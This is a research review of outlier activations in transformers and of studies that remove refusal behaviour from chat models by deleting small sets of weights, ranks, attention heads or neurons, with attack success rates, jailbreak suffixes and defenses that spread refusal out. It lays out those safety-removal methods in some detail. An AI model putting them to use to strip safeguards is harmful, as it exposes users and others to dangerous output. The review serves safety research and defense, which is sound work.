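Replacing massive activations with their average instead of zero left perplexity unchanged to the second decimal place in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and eight other models, so the finding that these values are constants holds up well. The damage from zeroing them follows no obvious rule. It is severe in the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 but slight in the smaller and larger versions. The size of the activations doesn't predict the damage either. Those in Gemma 3 exceed the usual 16-bit number format's limit of about 65,500, yet zeroing them barely affects Gemma-3-12B.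 Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for models to depend more on massive activations that appear and vanish suddenly, and Gemma-7B was an exception.

The search by size found no super weight in three of these models. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B collapse without their massive activations, much as their instruction-tuned versions did without their critical neurons. Gemma-2-9B, which was searched in its instruction-tuned version, gets only slightly worse without its massive activations, so it may really have no super weight.

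Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. Its predecessor from the same institute, OLMo-7B, is about the same size but has massive activations, and its performance collapses when they are set to zero. The newer model has lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (5.76 against 7.14) but higher perplexity on a set of web pages (12.35 against 10.60), so it isn't obviously weaker. The researchers didn't test which change in training eliminated the massive activations.

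### The dispute over whether models need outliers

Some researchers regard the outliers as a side effect of how models are built and trained. *Transformers Without Extreme Outliers*, or *TWEO* (2026), attributes them to the mechanics of training, independent of the data. Others think models need them. They argue that attention mixes the tokens' vectors in every layer, and that without attention sinks the vectors in a deep model would become too similar. They also cite a proof that sinks are unavoidable for a class of tasks in which the model must respond only to a trigger.

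A standard transformer uses a single residual stream both to hold intermediate results and to produce its final answer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested whether this double role causes outliers, which is one version of the side-effect view. If so, giving each job its own stream should remove them. Vemula built small models with an erasable working stream and a protected answer stream, which layers could add to but not overwrite.

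The outlier reappeared in the answer stream. In the models with 290 million weights, the largest coordinate there was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. But it was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token, while the standard model's largest coordinate was about equally large on both. Penalizing frequent writes to the answer stream concentrated the outlier further on the first token. Vemula concludes that the outliers are functional, because the model rebuilds them wherever it reads its answer from.

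A control in the same experiment weakens this conclusion. Vemula also trained a standard model with an extra normalization of the queries and keys. Its largest coordinate was 6.8 times the median and was much smaller on the first token than elsewhere. All four designs had similar perplexity, between 55.4 and 57.7, so models of this size can evidently do without a large value on the first token. Also, the outlier in the standard model without this normalization was equally large on all tokens, so it looks more like an outlier feature than a massive activation. The experiment shows that outliers can persist when the stream is redesigned, but not that models need them.

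Shi and colleagues conclude that attention sinks are useful but too dominant. They weakened the sink, without removing it, by masking some of the coordinates that the token with the massive activation passes to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on a set of difficult science questions. Gains of less than a point are modest support for their conclusion.

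### Training without outliers

If a model uses massive activations as a makeshift bias, giving it a real one may remove the need for them. Sun and colleagues gave every attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The model developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard version.

Adding the extra key and value didn't work in every model. When Owen and colleagues tried it on a Llama-style model with a billion weights, the largest activation was 1,512, compared with 1,416 in the unmodified model. In GPT-2 it did shrink the activations, but accuracy was lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. The extra key and value worked better when combined with a method that keeps the weights from varying too widely. In the Llama-style model, the largest activation then fell to 158, and average accuracy on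 seven tests rose from 50.3% to 52.0%.

Other researchers changed how models are trained. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that outlier coordinates form early in pretraining, and uses penalties on extreme activations to limit the outliers' effect in a model with a billion weights. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens without outliers forming.

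Park and colleagues argue that Adam, the usual training algorithm, lets particular coordinates grow out of proportion because it rescales the update to each weight separately. They made three changes to prevent this. First, they replaced Adam with Muon, which processes the update to a whole matrix at once. Second, they gave each normalization layer one learned multiplier shared by all coordinates, instead of the usual separate multiplier for each. Third, because they kept Adam for the table that turns tokens into vectors, they added a matrix after the table to spread any large values over many coordinates.

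To measure the result, they used excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest:

excess kurtosis = E[ ((X − μ)/σ)⁴ ] − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve. After training on 100 billion tokens, it was 1,818.56 in the model trained with Adam and 0.04 in the one trained with the full recipe. Changing only the optimizer, from Adam to Muon, left it at 1,575. At normal precision, the Adam and full-recipe models performed about equally well, averaging 41.5 and 41.4 over ten tests, with perplexities of 11.4 and 11.2. The full recipe slowed training by about 2%.

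The versions trained on a trillion tokens were then severely compressed, with both weights and activations reduced to 4 bits. The Adam model's average score fell to 26.5, barely above the roughly 25 expected from guessing, while the outlier-free model still scored 35.7.

The outlier-free model still had attention sinks, even without massive activations. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head can favor one token without any extreme values.

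Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, got rid of most of the sink as well. They multiplied each attention head's output by a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output = output · sigmoid(x · W)

A gate near zero lets a head contribute almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. In a mixture of experts with 15 billion weights, the average gate value was 0.116. Adding the gates reduced the largest activation, averaged over the layers, from 1,053 to 94, and the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The model also improved, with perplexity falling from 6.03 to 5.76 and accuracy rising from 58.8% to 60.8% on MMLU and from 52.9% to 55.3% in grade-school mathematics. The gates added about 200 million weights, but the extra weights don't explain the gains, because adding 400 million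 weights as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.96.

Qiu and colleagues also tried gating the values before attention mixed them. The largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that a sink can exist without massive activations.

The functional view is probably right that a head needs some way to contribute nothing. But these experiments show that it can do so without an extreme value, either by using a gate or by spreading its preference for one token over many coordinates. The standard recipe happens to favor the extreme value.

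### Capability or training recipe?

The fragility described here comes mainly from how a model is trained, and a model can be capable without it. The clearest evidence is the pair of models from Park and colleagues, which were about equally capable before compression. Afterward, one did no better than guessing, while the other kept most of its ability. Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B are further evidence because they have massive activations but hardly depend on them.

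Massive activations are still common in recent models. Chen and colleagues measured 24 open models from eight families, and 20 met the criterion for having them. The largest activation ranged from 122 in a small Qwen3.5 model to almost 700,000 in Gemma-3-27B. Peaks in mixture-of-experts models were 14 to 23 times lower than in dense models of similar size. In one series, the peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens of training to 10,240 after 20 trillion, so longer training did not remove the massive activations.

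Three of the four models that did not meet the criterion were from the Qwen3.5 series, whose activations are small throughout. Alibaba's Qwen team also led the work on gated attention, but Chen and colleagues do not say why the activations are small. They measured only the size of activations, and the Gemma results show that size is a poor guide to how much a model depends on them.

The case is less complete for super weights, because restoring the super activation in Llama-7B repaired only part of the damage from removing the super weight. Park and colleagues also tested their outlier-free model by rounding all its weights, not by deleting a few chosen ones. The model probably has no super weight, since the usual search for one starts with an activation spike, but it could still depend on a small set of weights that don't produce a spike.

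## How small a share of the weights does refusal depend on?

Deleting 1% to 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat (roughly 70 to 200 million) is enough to stop most of its refusals. By count alone, refusal is much less fragile than the ability to write, which collapsed in the older Llama-7B after one weight was deleted. The way researchers choose which weights to delete affects how much of the chat model's other ability survives and how far the finding extends to other models.

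### Scoring weights by their effect on refusals

Wei and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, because Meta had published the weights and had trained both models extensively for safety. They prepared two sets of examples. The safety set paired harmful requests with refusals that the 7B model had written, and the utility set paired ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. ("Utility" is their word for general ability.)

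For each example they computed the model's loss, which is high when the model finds the given response improbable:

L(x) = −log p(response | prompt)

Deleting a weight changes this loss. Measuring the change exactly would take a separate run for each of several billion weights, so they estimated it from the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as one weight varies. Deleting the weight W_ij moves it a distance of |W_ij| to zero, so the loss should change by about

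I(W_ij) = | W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij |

For example, a weight of 0.02 with a slope of 5 gets a score of 0.1. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly as the weight goes from its current value to zero. It also treats each weight separately, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination, like the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

A high score on the safety set doesn't show that a weight serves refusal in particular, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Wei and colleagues therefore used a set difference:

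S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

S_safety(q) is the q% of weights with the highest scores on refusals, and S_utility(p) is the p% with the highest scores on ordinary answers. Subtracting the second set from the first removes every weight that is in both. If 1,000 weights scored high on refusals and 600 of those also scored high on ordinary answers, 400 would be left to delete.

Their second method applies the same idea to ranks, the simple components that add up to a matrix. It finds the components that contribute most to a layer's output during refusals and those that contribute most during ordinary answers. It then removes only the part of the first group that is at right angles to the second.

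### Results on Llama 2

Wei and colleagues tested the model on 100 harmful requests from the same collection as the safety set but not included in it. They counted successful attacks in three conditions. In the first, the model received the plain request. In the second, the request ended with a suffix, a string of characters that a program had optimized to make models comply. In the third, the model produced five random responses to each request, and the attack succeeded if at least one lacked a refusal phrase. The second and third conditions left out the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

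The table gives attack success rates and average accuracy for the best combinations they found. The intact 7B model had an accuracy of 0.58.

| Model | Deleted | Plain request | With a suffix | Any of five responses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Under 1% of weights | 0.06–0.21 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.54–0.58 |
| 7B | 2–3% of weights | 0.70–0.92 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.51–0.53 |
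| 7B | Up to 2.5% of ranks | 0.65–0.71 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.57–0.59 |
| 13B | Under 1% of weights | 0.13–0.30 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 2.15% of weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 13B | Up to 2.5% of ranks | 0.30–0.41 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.60–0.62 |

The second row supports the usual summary that deleting 3% of the weights removes safety, where success rates approach 1 in all three conditions. But the model loses more ability than the summary's "mostly intact" suggests. Its score falls from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.53, a loss of a quarter to a third of its margin over blind guessing.

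Deleting less than 1% of the weights reduced accuracy less than larger deletions did, and in one case not at all, but the 7B model still refused at least 79% of plain requests. It did become much easier to jailbreak, mainly through attacks that added a suffix or sampled responses repeatedly. Some of this weakness predated the deletions, since the suffixes already had some success against the intact 7B model, though none against the intact 13B model.

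The best evidence that refusal can be cleanly separated from capability is the rank result in the 7B model, where plain requests succeeded about 70% of the time with no measurable loss of accuracy. In some of these runs, the change involved at most six of a matrix's 4,096 possible components. The 13B model was more resistant. It still refused most plain requests after four of its five best rank deletions, and the fifth raised the success rate to 91% but also lowered accuracy to 52%.

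A percentage of ranks also differs from a percentage of weights. In a square matrix 4,096 wide, 96 rank-one components are 2.3% of the total, but storing them takes about 786,000 numbers, nearly 5% as many as the full matrix contains.

Wei and colleagues searched a wide range of combinations and reported the ones that did best on these same tests, so the table shows results for only the most selective deletions. Their phrase list also doesn't measure whether a response without a refusal is harmful. The random deletion described earlier removed 10% of the weights, so it isn't a matched control for a targeted deletion of 3%.

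Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the subtraction on the 7B model and got a similar result. After they deleted 2.95% of the weights, 91% of plain requests succeeded, and accuracy on a compact set of tests fell from 52.2% to 47.1%. They did not run a random deletion for comparison.

### Most of what refusal needs, ability needs too

When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores without first subtracting those that ordinary answers need, the 7B model lost its safety entirely, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important component for refusals from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. Both models did no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that such a model stops refusing because it can no longer write grammatical text.

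The super weight may be part of the explanation. Llama-2-7B has one in both its base and chat versions, and deleting it should disrupt both refusals and ordinary answers. If the score detected this weight, it would rank high in both sets, and subtracting one set from the other would keep it from being deleted. Wei and colleagues didn't check for this because nobody had yet described super weights.

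Refusal depends on many more than 3% of the weights, including some that the whole model needs. The 3% are weights that matter to refusal and matter less to everything else. Finding them required a search that protected general ability. Whether the same search can isolate a skill such as arithmetic needs a separate test.

The 7B model still refused nearly all plain requests after losing up to 55% of its weights, as long as those weights had the lowest safety scores. Deleting low-scoring weights even made the model slightly more resistant to repeated sampling.

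To see where refusal and ability overlap, Wei and colleagues compared the top-scoring weights for each, layer by layer. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap was lower in the feed-forward layers than in attention, so refusal is probably easier to separate there.

They also trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 95% for about half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads and 78% for the worst. Yet deleting the most informative heads removed refusals less cleanly than the set difference did. Information about whether a request is harmful is available almost everywhere in the model, and locating it doesn't show which parts refusals depend on.

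### Freezing the weights doesn't protect refusals

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores would preserve refusals when they fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions. Freezing did little after training on 100 examples. The success rate on plain requests was 0.94 with nothing frozen, 0.94 with about half the weights frozen and 0.89 with two thirds frozen. It helped more after training on only ten examples, when freezing two thirds of the weights lowered the rate from 0.53 to 0.23.

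Deletion and fine-tuning can evidently undermine refusal through different weights. Wei and colleagues favor the explanation that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old safety mechanism, which would leave the frozen weights in place but with little effect.

Two other studies, cited in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), found that freezing did preserve safety. One froze neurons and the other froze a block of middle layers. The findings may conflict because the studies froze different units and used different training data. The layer result may also be unreliable, because Li and colleagues could not reproduce the method for locating those layers.

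### Refusal and single attention heads

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) altered one attention head at a time. Each alteration changed about 0.006% of the model's weights, or some 400,000 in a 7B model, which is far less than 3%. They ranked the heads by how much altering each one changed the model's predicted response to a harmful request.

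In Llama-2-7B-chat, altering the top-ranked head for each request raised the average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model other developers made from the same base, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Choosing a separate head for each request gives the search an advantage, but in Llama, one head chosen for a whole set of requests still raised the rate by about 60 percentage points, and three heads raised it by about 70. Zhou and colleagues compare this with the rank method of Wei and colleagues, which by Zhou's count changed about 5% of the weights to reach a similar rate.

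The effect depended more on how the heads were altered than on how many were altered. These results came from making the head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens and pass on their average. Shrinking the head's output almost to nothing raised success rates for a whole set of requests by at most three points.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal needs the head's output. If a model still refuses when a head's output is close to zero, but stops refusing when the head outputs an uninformative average, it may be stopping because the average is a misleading signal. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions ranked mostly different heads at the top. Zhou and colleagues think the head extracts information about harm, and that other parts of the model can compensate when its output is close to zero.

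Scores on five standard tests of general ability fell only slightly after the alteration, and they were usually higher than after two common methods of shrinking a model. Altering more than about three heads brought the attack success rate back down, because the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as failed attacks.

Some of the attention heads that refusal depends on seem to predate safety training. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna share many of the heads that matter most for safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, the chat model stayed nearly as safe. So the heads probably learned to detect harmful content during pretraining, and safety training taught other parts of the model to respond by refusing.

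Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, extended the search to Llama-3-8B and two Qwen models. They ranked heads by how strongly each writes along the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal vector for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones. When they removed the top-ranked heads, a judge model rated all four models' responses as more harmful.

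"A few" heads is a loose description of this result. The main example for Llama-3-8B involved 50 of its 1,024 heads, about 5%, and removing around 200 heads left the models' responses too short or incoherent to evaluate. Unlike the other models, the first-generation Qwen model increasingly replied that it didn't understand the request as it lost more heads. These replies made up 4% of its responses with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200 removed. Huang and colleagues treat them as a sign of confusion rather than recovered safety, though a phrase list could easily count them as refusals.

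### Different examples lead to different weights

If a model had one definite set of safety weights, a search using any reasonable sample of harmful requests should find it. Li and colleagues tested this by running each search on ten different sets of examples, in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They divided the number of units found in all ten runs by the number found in at least one. A value of 1 would mean the ten results were identical.

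| What the search ranks | Overlap of ten searches | After removing what ordinary answers need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by the gradient score | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, by their size and the size of their inputs | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in a low-rank add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The first row uses the score used for the deletion results in Llama 2. With the subtraction, only about a fifth of the weights found in at least one search were found in all of them. When each set of examples covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, sets with more similar content led to more overlap in the weights found. The correlation between content similarity and overlap was 0.51 to 0.77 for the two scores that rank individual weights.

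Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region, and that one may not exist. The first conclusion is well supported. But an overlap of 0.2 is far above chance, since ten random selections of a few percent of the weights would have almost no weights in common. Requiring all ten searches to agree is also strict, because many weights score close to the cutoff and a small change in the examples can move them across it.

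The experiment measured how similar the sets were, not what happens to a model that loses each one. If removing any one of several largely different sets stopped refusals, refusal would be spread over more weights than any one search finds, but it would also be easy to break in many places. Low overlap therefore doesn't mean that refusal is robust.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety in the weight changes that alignment produces. They subtracted the weights of five base models from those of their aligned versions and identified the directions in which the weights had moved most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

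Compared with random directions that kept an equal share of the change, these directions made mathematical training more useful and harmful training more harmful. This suggests that they are not specific to safety, since safety-specific directions should have affected the two kinds of training differently. In another test, where 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics, removing the change along these directions lowered both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy.

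The apparent conflict with the rank result in Llama 2 arises because the two experiments tested different things. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the strongest directions, and Wei and colleagues also found that the strongest component for refusals is essential to general ability. Wei and colleagues could cleanly separate refusal from ability only after they set aside the components that ordinary answers need. Both results are consistent with refusal and ability using mostly the same weights, except for a small remainder that someone can remove on its own.

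### Newer models, and training that spreads refusal out

Most of the evidence on newer models concerns attention heads and neurons, not individual weights. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) traced refusal in six models, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They compared requests that differ in a single word and identified heads that respond to the harmful word, neurons that pass the signal on, and heads that turn it into a refusal. Removing the first group of heads and the neurons weakened the signal from the refusal heads. Random removals of the same size served as a control.

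That test measured a signal inside the model, so it doesn't show what share of the weights refusal depends on. Chu and colleagues also did the reverse and strengthened all three kinds of parts. When the requests carried optimized suffixes, this raised the average share of safe responses from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four ordinary tests fell by only 1.7%. The parts they found therefore do influence whether a model refuses.

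Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, provide the most direct evidence on whether refusal has to depend on so small a share of the weights. In each of four models, they located the neurons behind refusals, then switched those neurons off in stages while training the model to refuse without them. At the end they switched the neurons back on and repeated the search from scratch, so that it could find any new set of neurons the model now relied on.

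A judge model assigned the scores below, giving 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 to a specific, convincing harmful answer. Each cell shows the average score before and after the extra training. The first column uses each request's highest score from five rounds of deletion.

| Model | Neurons deleted, first search method | Neurons deleted, second search method | Refusal direction removed |
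|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The scores before training show that selective deletion still works on models released after Llama 2 by three developers, even when the judge gives no credit for gibberish. Its effect on general ability is less clear. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call it negligible in their introduction, but they give a noticeable loss of ability as one reason for switching the neurons off in stages.

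After the training, deletion was much less effective in all four models, although Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained partly vulnerable. The improvement also extended to the second search method and to the refusal direction, neither of which was used in the training. General ability changed little. On Winogrande, Gemma-2-2B fell from 65.4% to 63.9% and Llama-3-8B rose from 64.3% to 67.2%. Each of the four models refused at most 4% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. An earlier defense gave Llama-3-8B similar protection against two of the three kinds of tampering, but with that defense the model refused 48% of the same harmless requests.

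Huang and colleagues had already reported a similar effect with attention heads. When they switched off random heads during safety training, the resulting models could lose more heads than before and stay safe. Refusal therefore depends on a small share of the weights at least partly because of how developers usually train models, just as extreme activations depend on training and some recipes avoid them. Neither result shows that refusals would survive further training, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude from the attacks they defend against.

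## Does deleting these parts remove safety or only the wording of refusals?

Most deletion experiments on refusal check whether the usual refusal phrases have disappeared. A model that no longer writes "I'm sorry" when asked for help with fraud may now be helping, but it may also be warning that fraud is a crime or writing something irrelevant, and in those two cases only the wording has changed. Studies that examined the content of the responses found all three outcomes, in proportions that varied widely between models.

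Attacks through the prompt show how large the difference can be. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that puts harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored with a phrase list, but in 2.7% when scored by a judge model that assessed the quality of the answers. They read 50 of Vicuna's responses, and 31 only translated the request back into English. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already found that the automated methods of the time greatly overstated the effect of jailbreaks compared with human judgment. Many of those methods counted anything except a refusal as a success. The paper also reports that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make a model less capable, so a model can comply and still give a useless answer.

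### Fifty neurons and 520 harmful requests

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, examined what a model writes once its usual refusal is gone. They applied their method to 13 models but counted responses in detail only for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. Liu and colleagues used these scores to measure how strongly the model leans toward refusing:

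refusal gap = average score of refusing openings − average score of complying openings

"Sorry" opens a refusal, and "Sure" opens a compliant answer. A positive gap between refusing and complying openings predicts a refusal, and this prediction was right for 94% to 100% of harmful requests in three model families.

They ranked the 350,208 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B by their influence on the gap and deleted the outgoing weights of the top 50, or 0.014% of the neurons. The gap shrank by 64% on the 16 requests used in the search and by 57% on 200 others. Deleting 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%. They also copied the top 50 neurons' activity on harmful requests into the model while it read harmless ones, and the model refused all six harmless requests they tried.

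Liu and colleagues then gave the damaged model 520 harmful requests, and by their count the response format changed for 80% of them. In 296 cases (57%), a formulaic refusal became a warning. For example, when asked for a hacking tutorial, the intact model replied that it was unable to assist, while the damaged model gave no tutorial but warned that breaking into someone's computer is illegal and can have severe legal consequences. In another 96 cases (18%), the response became unclear. Only three responses counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers.

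The unclear responses make this result less certain. In one, the damaged model answered a request for text denying climate change by beginning an article titled "The Climate Change Myth", which looks more like compliance than refusal. If all 96 unclear responses were harmful, the total would rise from 3 to 99 of 520, or 19%, and the model would still withhold help in about four out of five cases.

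A shorter test in the same paper seems to contradict the count. When Liu and colleagues deleted the top 50 neurons and let the model write 60 tokens, 12 of the 14 requests it had previously refused "flipped" to compliance. This test probably sorted responses into only two groups and counted a warning without a refusal phrase as compliance. If so, the results agree, since 76% of the 520 responses became warnings, unclear or compliant, compared with 86% in the short test. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. An appendix also reports "compliance" with up to 15 of 16 requests after deletions chosen by their effect on later words of the refusal, but it doesn't define compliance.

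The researchers also found a difference between a reply's opening and its content when they studied a model's willingness to correct false claims. They deleted ten neurons from the smaller Qwen3.5-2B and asked it to confirm that London is the capital of France. It began with "Yes, that is correct" but then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. Someone who checked only the first word would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost this fact.

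### Is there a sturdier layer underneath?

Liu and colleagues interpret their results as three layers of safety. The top layer is the formulaic refusal, and deleting the first 50 neurons breaks it. The middle layer is a tendency to warn about harm, which survived the deletion of 500 neurons. The lowest layer is factual knowledge, which the model used to argue against harmful premises after 200 or more deletions. They call this layer indestructible under all the conditions they tested. They attribute the two lower layers to pretraining. In their view, attention and the residual stream carry these layers, so deleting feed-forward neurons can't affect them.

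Their own data cast doubt on "indestructible". In the short test, deleting 1,000 neurons made the model comply with all 14 requests it had previously refused, and complying openings came to score higher than refusing ones. Some of these responses may again have been warnings or arguments, but the paper doesn't sort them by type. The lower layers have also survived only one kind of damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address attention, where Zhou and colleagues found single heads that strongly affect refusal in Llama 2.

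The evidence that pretraining is the source is indirect. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found no detectable change in the weights of the 50 neurons they had identified. The base model already leaned slightly toward refusing, with a gap of about 4, compared with about 16 after instruction tuning. So the neurons probably existed before safety training, much like the attention heads that Llama-2-7B-chat shares with Vicuna, but that doesn't establish where the warnings come from.

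Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give a reason to expect a model to keep giving warnings after it stops refusing. They studied three chat models from the Llama and Qwen2 families, comparing each model's internal vectors at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input. At the end of the request, the vectors for harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the input, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. The models had represented these requests as harmful but still accepted them.

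Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects. They took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. When they shifted the models' internal vectors in the direction associated with harmfulness, the models tended to answer yes, but they still answered no when the shift was in the direction associated with refusal. Deleting the refusal signal could therefore leave a model able to tell that a request is harmful.

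But a model can represent a request as harmful and still help with it. Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. These models complied with harmful requests even though their internal representation of harm had barely changed and they could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The warnings from Qwen3-4B are better evidence of remaining safety than an internal signal, because a user would receive them.

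### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

When Liu and colleagues deleted 50 neurons, the effect varied widely between model families. The refusal gap shrank by 61% in Qwen3-4B in this comparison, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B or the Gemma 4 model they tested. They conclude that Qwen concentrates refusal in a few feed-forward neurons and Llama spreads it more widely. Gemma 2 has an extra normalization step that rescales each feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and they think this keeps the deletion from affecting refusal.

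Some of these differences come from how the researchers searched for neurons. In one comparison, choosing 50 neurons by gradients shrank the gap in Llama-3.2-3B by 49%, while their own method shrank it by 34%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43% and 30%. Their standard search also picks the wrong neurons in models with Gemma's extra normalization unless it is corrected. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B by deleting neurons they had found in other ways, so this kind of damage is possible in the Gemma 2 family too.

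The gap also can't show whether a model has started to help or to warn. Liu and colleagues did have Llama-3.2-3B write responses to a few requests. After they deleted 50 neurons, it complied with 5 of the 12 it had previously refused. After they deleted 1,000, it complied with all 12 by their count, but roughly half of its responses were degraded, some with words run together into nonsense. The count for Qwen3-4B separates warnings from harmful answers, but they report no such count for Llama or Gemma.

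### Ten models that also process images

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with 2 to 32 billion weights. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, and it counted a response as compliance only if it contained substantive harmful content. It counted a bare warning or an evasive answer as a refusal. By this standard, most of the changed responses from Qwen3-4B would also have been refusals.

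The researchers looked for neurons whose activity raised the probability of a refusal and silenced those they confirmed had this effect. They then repeated the search twice to find backups, which take over when other neurons are silenced. They use "neuron" for single outputs of attention as well as for parts of the feed-forward layer. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, so a single search would have missed many backups. They silenced each neuron by fixing its activity at its average for harmless requests, not at zero, which keeps its usual output but removes any sign that the current request is harmful.

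The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total or less. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on harmful requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different collection. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by at most 0.3 points in the seven models that completed it, and perplexity rose by at most 7.4%.

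Li, Zhang and colleagues also scored the second collection with a list of 17 refusal phrases. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell by each measure. The last two columns divide the drop measured by the judge by the drop measured by the phrase list, first for this collection and then for 472 other harmful requests. A ratio near zero means the model used the phrases less often but withheld help almost as often as before.

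| Model | Lost, by judge | Lost, by phrase list | Ratio | Ratio on 472 other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 21.0 | 22.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.5 | 28.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.0 | 21.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 11.5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.0 | 17.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.5 | 18.0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5 | 30.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
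| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 7.5 | 35.0 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.5 | 28.0 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0 | 23.5 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Refusal rates fell by an average of about 25 points when measured with the phrase list and 10 when measured by the judge, so the phrase list overstated the damage by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers conclude that eight of the ten models lost actual refusals because their ratios in the last column are at least 0.37. That is generous for Qwen3-VL-32B, because even with the higher ratio, the drop measured by the judge was little more than a third of the drop measured with the phrase list.

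Gemma-4-31B shows that the ratio depends on the requests as well as the model. On one collection of requests, it lost refusal phrases but almost no refusals as counted by the judge. On the other, silencing the same neurons reduced the judge's count nearly as much as the phrase list's. The model's judged refusal rate also fell 17.5 points on requests like those used in the search, another sign that the zero effect Liu and colleagues found in Gemma 4 doesn't apply to every search and every model in the series.

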